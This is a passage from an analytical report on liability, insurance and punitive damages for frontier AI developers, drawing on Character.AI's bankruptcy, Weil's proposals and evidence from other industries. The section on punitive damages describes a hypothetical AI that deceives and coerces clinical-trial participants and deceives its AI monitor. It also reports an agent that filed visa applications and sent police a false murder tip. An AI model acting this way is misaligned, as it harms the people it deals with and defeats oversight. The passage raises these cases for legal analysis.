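A developer that can pay $500 million behaves like the earlier developer that expected to pay for only half the harm. It spends $20 million under strict liability and $40 million under negligence, because due care there frees it from all liability. A developer that can pay only $200 million spends nothing under either standard, since it would rather risk losing everything than pay for due care.

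The earlier thresholds of 40% and two-thirds are equal to $400 million and about $667 million. When the developer can pay an amount between them, negligence produces more safety spending than strict liability. Above that range the two standards work equally well, and below it neither works.

The advantage of negligence depends on courts recognising due care. If they could verify only the first $20 million of precautions, as in the earlier example, a developer that could pay $700 million would spend $40 million under strict liability and $20 million under negligence. But one that could pay only $300 million would spend nothing under strict liability and still $20 million under negligence. So the argument that strict liability encourages safety research is strongest for the richest developers.

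Strict liability is also less likely to stop a developer with limited assets from releasing a risky model. In the earlier example, strict liability stopped a release that would have earned $50 million, because precautions and accidents together cost at least $60 million. If the developer can pay only $500 million, its lowest expected cost falls to $45 million, so it releases the model. It also takes less care than it would under negligence, so society loses $20 million, compared with $10 million under negligence.

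When the harm could exceed what a developer can pay, liability does least to encourage precautions that limit the size of a disaster. Weil observes in a Noema essay that a company already facing bankruptcy has no further reason to care how much worse the harm gets. A developer that can pay $500 million gains nothing from a safeguard that would reduce the loss from $1 billion to $600 million. Even a large company that has the money may face a similar limit, because judges sometimes restrict liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

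Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money, as most AI safety work does. A dollar spent on precautions is a dollar that victims can no longer collect, so precautions are cheaper for a firm that expects to go bankrupt. The effect is small when accidents are unlikely. If the developer's safety spending came out of its $500 million, its expected costs under strict liability at the four levels of precaution would be $50 million, $44 million, $49.2 million and $69.4 million, and it would still spend only $20 million.

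### What claimants can recover from Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In Chapter 11, a company reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Families had sued the company over suicides and self-harm among teenagers who used the app.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. It also cites 404 Media's report of the chief executive's declaration, according to which the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Those figures suggest that the company would have been in financial trouble even without lawsuits. A developer can run out of money for ordinary business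 reasons while claims against it are still pending.

Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the company raised no other money and all creditors ranked equally, each would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar, before legal fees. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that Disney's bid was for a non-exclusive licence, so creditors could receive more if other assets are sold. People with injury claims could receive less, because secured lenders are ordinarily paid first and further judgments would divide the money among more creditors.

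The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer would get the technology without liability for the old lawsuits, and claimants would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The court scheduled an auction for 1 December and a hearing for 3 and 4 December. A coalition of state attorneys general reserved the right to object, but Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their concerns as child safety, age checks and privacy, not compensation. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it planned to wind the platform down if no suitable bidder appeared.

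Character.AI is a poor guide to the solvency of frontier developers because it had stopped training its own foundation models to save money, while OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new funds. But the case shows that the standard of liability matters little once a developer cannot pay its debts. A family that won under strict liability would have the same priority among creditors as a family that proved negligence.

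### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure against harm they cannot pay for. Developers have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of his premium covering losses that his victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring liability insurance improves care if insurers can observe how much care is taken. Suppose the developer with $200 million must insure the full $1,000 million loss. If the insurer can observe care, the fair premiums are $100 million, $50 million, $20 million and $10 million when the developer spends $0, $20 million, $40 million and $65 million on care. The developer's total costs are then $100 million, $70 million, $60 million and $75 million,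 so it spends the ideal $40 million on care.

If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge the same premium however careful the developer is. A fully insured developer then gains nothing from precautions and takes none. Without insurance, the developer with $500 million would have spent $20 million on precautions under strict liability, so insurance makes the outcome worse. Shavell therefore finds that a minimum asset requirement can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because it leaves the loss with the developer.

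*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to find an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy, or raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk itself. Developers would also need insurance to train advanced systems. A regulator would have to measure capabilities and set the amount of coverage. The insurer would have to estimate the chance and size of the harm, and how much the developer's precautions reduced them.

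Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers can do this, because the risks are deeply uncertain, some of the possible losses are unprecedented, and insurers usually cap what they will pay. Some scholars also think people overstate how well insurers supervise their customers. Weil answers that a developer should not deploy a model if neither insurers nor investors will accept the risk.

That answer is persuasive if insurers refuse because the model is dangerous, but they may also refuse because they lack data. Shavell points out that a mandate can block activities whose benefits exceed their risks, especially when the benefits come later. A start-up with $50 million could not pay for both $40 million of precautions and a $20 million premium unless investors advanced the other $10 million, even if its model would later earn $200 million. The best mandate may therefore require less than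 full cover.

### What insurers were covering in 2026

Insurers were mostly trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Ordinary business policies had long covered AI losses by default because they did not mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

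A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms. Exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies by November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

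Erin Kenneally told the podcast behind Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies to replace the lost cover. Her company aims to provide insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He had seen very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). It was also unclear whether existing policies covered losses from rogue AI agents.

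These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter to developers, because a victim who cannot collect from an uninsured deployer has more reason to sue the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public records in 2024 whether frontier developers had liability insurance or, if so, how much.

Insurers worry most about many losses arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance in any year of an AI accident costing $10 million. If the accidents are independent, an insurer covering them all can expect to pay about $100 million a year. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover the bad year. Frontier AI resembles the second case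 because many businesses depend on a few models.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal would make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused harm that its developer could afford to compensate, and the circumstances suggested that the harm could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and also deceives the less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants as punitive damages, so each receives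 $20 million as well as the $100,000.

Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. Each participant's share, CP/CT, is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1%.

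EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is tied to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. If EP and EA are equal, the award is $2 billion × 1% × 1 = $20 million. If EP is half of EA, the award is $10 million. This adjustment gives developers less credit for preventing small, embarrassing failures without reducing the catastrophic risk.

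The method could correct the incentive in the safety-spending example. A developer that can pay only $200 million leaves $800 million of the harm from any accident uncompensated. At the four levels of spending, the expected uncompensated loss is $80 million, $40 million, $16 million and $8 million. If the developer were certain to pay the amount for its level of spending after a near miss, its total costs would again be $100 million, $70 million, $60 million and $75 million, so it would spend $40 million.

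But near misses are not certain. The clinical trial example sets CT at the $10 million of actual harm, although the formula calls for expected harm. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring anyone, punitive damages of $2 billion would make the developer expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Using the expected harm of $1 million would raise the total award to $20 billion, which would correct the incentive if the developer could pay it. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the award would be $200 billion. The rarer the near misses, the more likely the punitive award itself is to bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect that they are.

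Some near misses also injure nobody. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Such an event may reveal a serious problem, but without a compensable injury no one can bring the lawsuit that Weil's method depends on.

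N is the hardest number for a jury to estimate. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a model could cause each type of catastrophe, estimate how likely it would be to do so, and add up the expected losses. The total would be a minimum, since the experts might overlook some possibilities. Critics can object that a jury would be guessing about events that have never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the model failed.

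Weil's formula limits that advantage. N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the model, so Weil wants the jury to ignore the later failure when judging probabilities. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to raise their probability estimates. His reply is still fair insofar as regulators need similar forecasts and have to make them earlier.

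Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could seldom prove in an AI case. Courts also hesitate to award punitive damages that are many times the compensatory damages, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil argues that punitive damages exist partly to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too weakly, and that state courts or legislatures could change the rules. Legislation seems more realistic, since a legislature can announce the rule in advance.

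### Sharing the cost across the industry

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American system of liability and compulsory insurance for civilian nuclear power. Each reactor operator now buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if losses from one accident exceed that cover. The law also limits the operators' total liability, so losses above the limit fall on victims or the public.

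An AI version would not require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but legislators would have to choose the size of the fund, the limit on liability and each company's share. A fund that guarantees compensation can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose five developers, each able to pay $500 million, agree to split any $1 billion loss equally. Victims would receive full compensation instead of half, but the responsible developer would lose only $200 million instead of $500 million, so it would spend nothing on safety under either reasonable care or strict liability.

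The fund could give its members a reason to supervise one another. If one developer spent $40 million on precautions instead of nothing, the chance of harm would fall from 10% to 2%, saving each of the other four $16 million in expected contributions, or $64 million in total. They would therefore benefit from making good precautions a condition of membership. However, they would need access to a competitor's safety programme and might need an exemption from competition law.

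Weil objects that Price-Anderson suits nuclear power, which regulators know how to make safe, but not frontier AI. He wants AI developers and their insurers to bear the risk of extreme losses, and he thinks a limit on liability makes sense only if the main purpose is compensation. Supporters of a fund can reply that unlimited liability deters no better than a limit set at the most a developer could pay. That reply fails if the limit is lower than that, or if near-miss damages could make developers pay for the rest of the risk.

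### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

The proposals are part of a wider disagreement about how much of AI governance tort law can do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should fill the gap until there is adequate regulation, and supplement that regulation afterwards. Very large harms are one of their main reasons for giving it this limited role. They add that liability relies on companies judging their own risks well, and the company most eager to release models may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

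Weil wants liability to be the main policy, with others covering what it misses. He contrasts AI with climate change, where governments can put a price on each ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. He expects the risk of a given AI decision to be hard to measure beforehand, but much of the harm to be traceable to a particular system. He would use near-miss damages for catastrophic risks, and compulsory insurance as a check on overconfident developers.

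Weil also argues that regulation is good at enforcing established precautions but poor at making companies look for new ones. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look, but a weaker one when they cannot pay in full for the harm, so his argument depends on near-miss damages or insurance working.

The disagreement is narrower than the labels make it sound. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference, weak enforcement across borders or governments that take over AI companies. Weil also accepts that protection against hostile states may require regulation and direct government help. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that compulsory insurance that covers more than a company could pay itself could reduce the problem of very large accidents. Their article cites Price-Anderson only as an example of how legislation can change tort law, though Weil reads them as suggesting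 it as a possible model for AI.

They differ mainly over what to rely on when nobody can estimate the risk well. If juries and insurers cannot estimate it credibly, near-miss damages and premiums will be badly wrong, but a regulator can still require basic tests and containment. If they can, liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to the developer. Insurers are excluding AI partly because they have so little loss history, so for now van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case on catastrophic harm. In 2026, Ramakrishnan went further, arguing that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that regulation is urgently needed.

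The Trump administration has moved towards liability without adopting the changes Weil considers necessary. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Existing law does not require frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe or to pay for one they narrowly avoided.

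## What happened to safety and innovation when other industries' liability rules changed?

Companies in other industries have generally taken more care when they expected to pay for more of the harm they caused. It is much less clear whether strict liability made them more careful than negligence rules did. Studies of chemical spills and workplace accidents compare the two standards directly, with conflicting results in both fields. Much of the other good evidence comes from changes in how much companies could expect to pay or how insurers priced the risk.

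### Chemical spills under strict liability

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst toxic waste sites. States passed similar laws for the remaining sites, but not all of them imposed strict liability. The number that did rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995, and the rest relied on negligence.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) used these differences to test whether strict liability reduced the damage from spills. They counted the people injured in chemical spills in each state and year from 1987 to 1995, and adjusted for differences in industry, population density and politics. Three versions of the comparison gave very different results.

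| Comparison | Injuries under strict liability, relative to negligence |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of states | More than twice as many |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Allowing for the reasons states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

States with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so the accidents may have led to the law. This could explain why strict liability looks harmful in the first two rows. For the third comparison, Alberini and Austin replaced the actual law with an estimate of how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills, industry, education levels and politics. The improvement was slow, with injuries in strict liability states taking about five years to fall by 10%. In a revised version of the article, Alberini and Austin (2002) again concluded that strict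 liability made spills less frequent and less severe.

The third comparison is the most credible, but it is fragile. If a state changes its law after an unusually bad run of accidents, accidents may fall on their own and make the law look successful. Alberini and Austin also had no data on what companies spent on precautions or how much pollution insurance they carried. Companies in every state already faced strict federal liability for the worst sites, so the study can measure only what the state laws added.

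The effect also varied by chemical. In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Alberini and Austin (1998) found that the liability standard did not affect the number of halogenated solvent spills, after controlling for the number and type of factories in each state. It did affect spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, and small firms caused a disproportionate share of those spills under strict liability.

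In the 1999 study, states that could impose punitive damages on a polluter who left the clean-up to the state had about a third fewer injuries. That estimate deserves little weight, because it comes from the same simple comparison that made strict liability look harmful.

### Handing dangerous work to small firms

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed over its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Officials soon discovered that both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and that Kepone dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid, as Alberini and Austin recount.

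Their 1999 figures suggest that this was not an isolated case. In states with strict liability, having 1% more small plants (fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more spill injuries, while the number of larger plants had no association with injuries. In states that relied on negligence, having 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. One explanation is that large companies facing strict liability passed their riskiest work to firms with few assets to lose.

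Another possibility is that risky work did not move between firms, and that small firms took less care than large ones because they could not pay for a serious spill anyway. Alberini and Austin (2002) suggest that small firms in strict liability states may have specialised in riskier processes, but that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

A disease may appear many years after a worker is exposed to a hazardous substance, which gives a company time to separate the dangerous work from its other assets, or to close, before anyone sues. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this behaviour and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a marked rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* (Barney, Edwards and Ringleb) likewise found that companies facing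 claims over hazardous exposure were less likely to keep every stage of production in-house.

These two studies measured how companies organised production, not how many workers fell ill. Other changes could also have contributed. Federal workplace safety regulation began in the same period, and some of its requirements, such as formal emergency plans, did not apply to smaller firms.

In theory, strict liability gives a large company more reason than negligence does to hand dangerous work to another company, because it must pay for the harm it causes even when it has taken reasonable care. None of these studies cleanly measured that difference. Ringleb and Wiggins examined a general increase in liability, which could encourage spin-offs under either standard.

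### Workplace accidents after the move to no-fault compensation

In the early twentieth century, American states replaced negligence with no-fault liability for injuries at work. Under the old rules, even a careless employer could avoid paying by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the danger was a normal part of the job, or that the injured worker had been partly to blame. Workers' compensation made employers pay regardless of who was at fault, but at fixed rates and generally without a lawsuit.

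James Chelius's *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976) found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after states replaced negligence liability with workers' compensation. Price Fishback's *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987) found that deaths in coal mines rose after the same change.

The two results are compatible if employers controlled the important precautions in factories and workers controlled them in mines. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine, but a mine owner found it harder to supervise miners who worked in scattered underground rooms and were often paid by the ton. Fishback argues that preventing accidents cost mine owners more than compensating for them, while miners who could count on better compensation had less reason to give up earnings for safety.

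The accident model predicts the coal result when strict liability comes without a defence of contributory negligence, and workers' compensation had largely abolished that defence. The result is therefore a warning about strict liability for harms that AI users could prevent themselves, but we can infer little from it about strangers such as the freight company.

Neither study isolates the effect of the liability standard, because the reform also changed the amount of compensation. Injured workers received more on average, and more reliably, although the fixed rates were lower than a successful lawsuit might have brought. Employers also recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less.

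### When parent companies had less to lose

In 1998, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* reduced how much some companies could expect to pay while leaving the standard of liability unchanged. Superfund liability is strict, but a parent company ordinarily does not have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts made parents pay for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to control it. The Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting facility itself or abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud.

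*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where the decision newly protected parent companies with plants in regions where courts had already protected them. The two groups were about equal in size, and the study compared plants that had the same parent and used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution from the newly protected group rose by 5–9% relative to the other group.

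Increased output does not explain the extra pollution, since production and employment did not change measurably. The plants became 15–17% less likely to modify equipment or otherwise change their production processes to reduce pollution, though changes in operating practices, such as better record-keeping, did not become less common. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, as the theory of judgment-proof defendants predicts. Investors seem to have understood the benefit, because the shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the oral arguments in the case.

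The study is stronger evidence than the spill studies because it covers a large number of plants and makes comparisons within companies, but it has weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can penalise false reports. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the result depends on a minority of plants. Much of the measured pollution was deliberate disposal, for example in landfills, which companies control more fully than accidents.

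Polluters were strictly liable both before and after the decision, so the result cannot show whether a negligence rule would have worked better. It suggests that a rule's effect depends on which company has to pay. If an AI developer could put its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts refused to hold the parent liable, either standard would be much less effective.

### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

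From the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Each owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting, and fuel taxes supplied most of the funds' money.

By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged according to risk. One asked as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy, but would save its owner over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting future savings.

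Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leak rates in the three states before and after the change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
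| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But the rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Stations closed at about the same overall rate in both states. The difference came from leaks at stations still operating, which suggests that Michigan's owners had closed the most leak-prone sites or replaced old tanks sooner.

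That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. Private insurance would then account for a reduction of a little under one leak per 100 facilities, or about 2,000 leaks over the eight years, which is still a large effect.

Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because Michigan inspected at least 30% of its tanks each year, buyers normally tested a site's soil before purchase, and an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. A more basic limitation is that the study follows one policy change in one state, so something else particular to Michigan could have contributed to the result.

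The Michigan result concerns the price of insurance. Station owners in all three states had to be able to pay for leaks, and the reform did not change the standard of liability. The result supports the theory that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe risk. It also suggests a problem for an AI compensation fund modelled on Price-Anderson, the shared scheme for nuclear accidents, if the fund charged careful and careless developers the same amount. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that insurance can work where small firms escape fines through bankruptcy and ignore rules on managing risk.

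### Research and new products

Liability can encourage research by making safer designs more valuable, or discourage it by making any new product a legal risk. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found both effects in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), which compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher liability costs went with more research spending and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. At the average level, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

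Cause and effect are hard to separate in this comparison. A company that introduces many new products may attract more lawsuits because its products are unfamiliar, which would make liability appear to encourage innovation. The study also measured the cost of liability, so it cannot show whether a negligence rule with the same cost would have had a different effect.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in legal risk. Around 1990, after jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them was expensive. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants then fell sharply compared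 with other medical devices. They found no significant fall in patenting of the materials themselves, which had many other uses.

DuPont's implant business was too small to cover the cost of the lawsuits. A frontier developer could be in a similar position if it earned small fees from a medical start-up and faced large claims from the start-up's patients. It might refuse to supply medical companies while continuing to improve its models for everyone else. DuPont usually won its cases, so its withdrawal also shows that a supplier may leave a market even when the law would not hold it liable. A negligence standard would not prevent such withdrawals if each case required a long and costly trial.

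### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

Gary Schwartz's *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (1994) reviewed research on car accidents, medical malpractice, defective products and other fields. He rejected the claim that people respond to liability as precisely as economic models assume, but accepted the more moderate claim that liability prevents a meaningful amount of harm. He argued that liability works less well when harm results from a moment's inattention or when the person responsible does not know the law. Large institutions are better at assessing their legal risks and often carry much of the cost themselves.

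On that reasoning, frontier developers should respond to liability more than most defendants, because they employ lawyers and make deliberate decisions about testing and release. But Schwartz also thought economists should spend less effort fine-tuning liability rules, because behaviour follows them only roughly. If he was right, the choice between negligence and strict liability may matter less than whether victims can sue successfully and collect what they win.

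The findings about avoiding liability apply only partly to frontier AI. A company with few assets could take over pesticide production, but it could not easily train a frontier model, which requires enormous computing power. Developers could more easily hand over risky tasks, such as testing hacking agents or running a model for customers in dangerous fields. The *Bestfoods* evidence is relevant to those arrangements because it comes from large corporate groups.

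The insurance evidence is harder to apply to AI. Insurers could predict leaks from a tank's age, material and number of walls, and they had thousands of past leaks to learn from. Nobody has found similarly reliable signs that an AI model will cause a disaster. AI also changes much faster than fuel tanks, which stay in the ground for decades. In the spill study, the benefit of strict liability built up over several years, and a developer may replace its models several times in that time.

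A similar study of AI disasters would be nearly impossible because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. On average, the industry would have one disaster every 20 years. If a new liability rule reduced the risk by a fifth, the industry would have one every 25 years, and no researcher could detect the difference soon enough to be useful. By contrast, Michigan alone had about 25,000 facilities with fuel tanks in 1990 and more than a thousand leaks a year.

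Researchers would also lack a good comparison group. A station in Illinois could keep its old tanks while one in Michigan replaced them, but a developer usually releases the same model in every state. If one large state adopted strict liability, the developer might make the model safer everywhere, and comparing states would then show no effect even though the law had worked. Researchers could instead compare a developer's behaviour before and after the law, but they would struggle to separate the law's effect from that of rapid changes in the models.

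Smaller and more frequent harms are easier to study. If developers had to report incidents in a consistent way, researchers could track how often chatbots gave dangerous medical advice or agents deleted customers' files, and compare products that faced different legal risks. They could also measure safety spending and release delays directly, as Akey and Appel measured changes to production processes. But precautions that reduce everyday errors may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so a liability rule could do well on those measures while barely reducing the largest risks.

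## Which AI laws and bills rest on reasonable care?

No American law in force sets a duty of reasonable care specifically for frontier developers. California's legislature passed a bill that would have done so in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state laws enacted since then mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Federal proposals would impose a duty of care, while other bills would shield developers from liability if they meet set conditions.

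### California's vetoed duty of care

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Its central duty, as quoted by Choi, was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

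The version of the bill introduced in February 2024 let a developer avoid most requirements if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. By the summer, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. In August, after Anthropic and other companies objected to parts of the bill, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

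The change moved the duty from something close to an obligation of result towards an obligation of means. If a developer runs every known test and still cannot tell whether its model could help someone build a weapon, it cannot honestly give assurance about the model, but it may well have taken reasonable care.

Under the final text, a court judging that care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so, as in the tugboat radio case, a developer could not have won just by matching its competitors.

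The August amendments also weakened enforcement. They removed a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges for false certifications. The state attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a violation, but could have collected penalties only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill even after these changes. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, argued that the law should regulate applications because safety depends on what people do with a model. Other critics worried that the bill would hurt openly released models, because their developers cannot control what users do with them. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

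Developers already owe a duty of care to people they foreseeably put at risk, and Choi pointed out that courts could already hear negligence claims without SB 1047. Some opponents therefore exaggerated when they described the bill's duty of care as a new and unbounded liability. The bill would have made the duty more certain when someone else used a model in an attack. Courts sometimes hold that a company has no duty to prevent crimes by strangers, but SB 1047 expressly covered models that "materially enabled" such an attack.

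Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models. He objected more to the bill's scope than to reasonable care as a standard.

### The disclosure laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which contains no general duty of care. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that under SB 53 companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The reasoning is that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the first step is to gather evidence.

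Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and manage the dangers of using models in-house. The law lets these developers decide how to address each topic, but it penalises them if they break their own frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature's version of June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the final version dropped the ban.

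| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
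| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York has already opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It follows the same general model but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such state requirement according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

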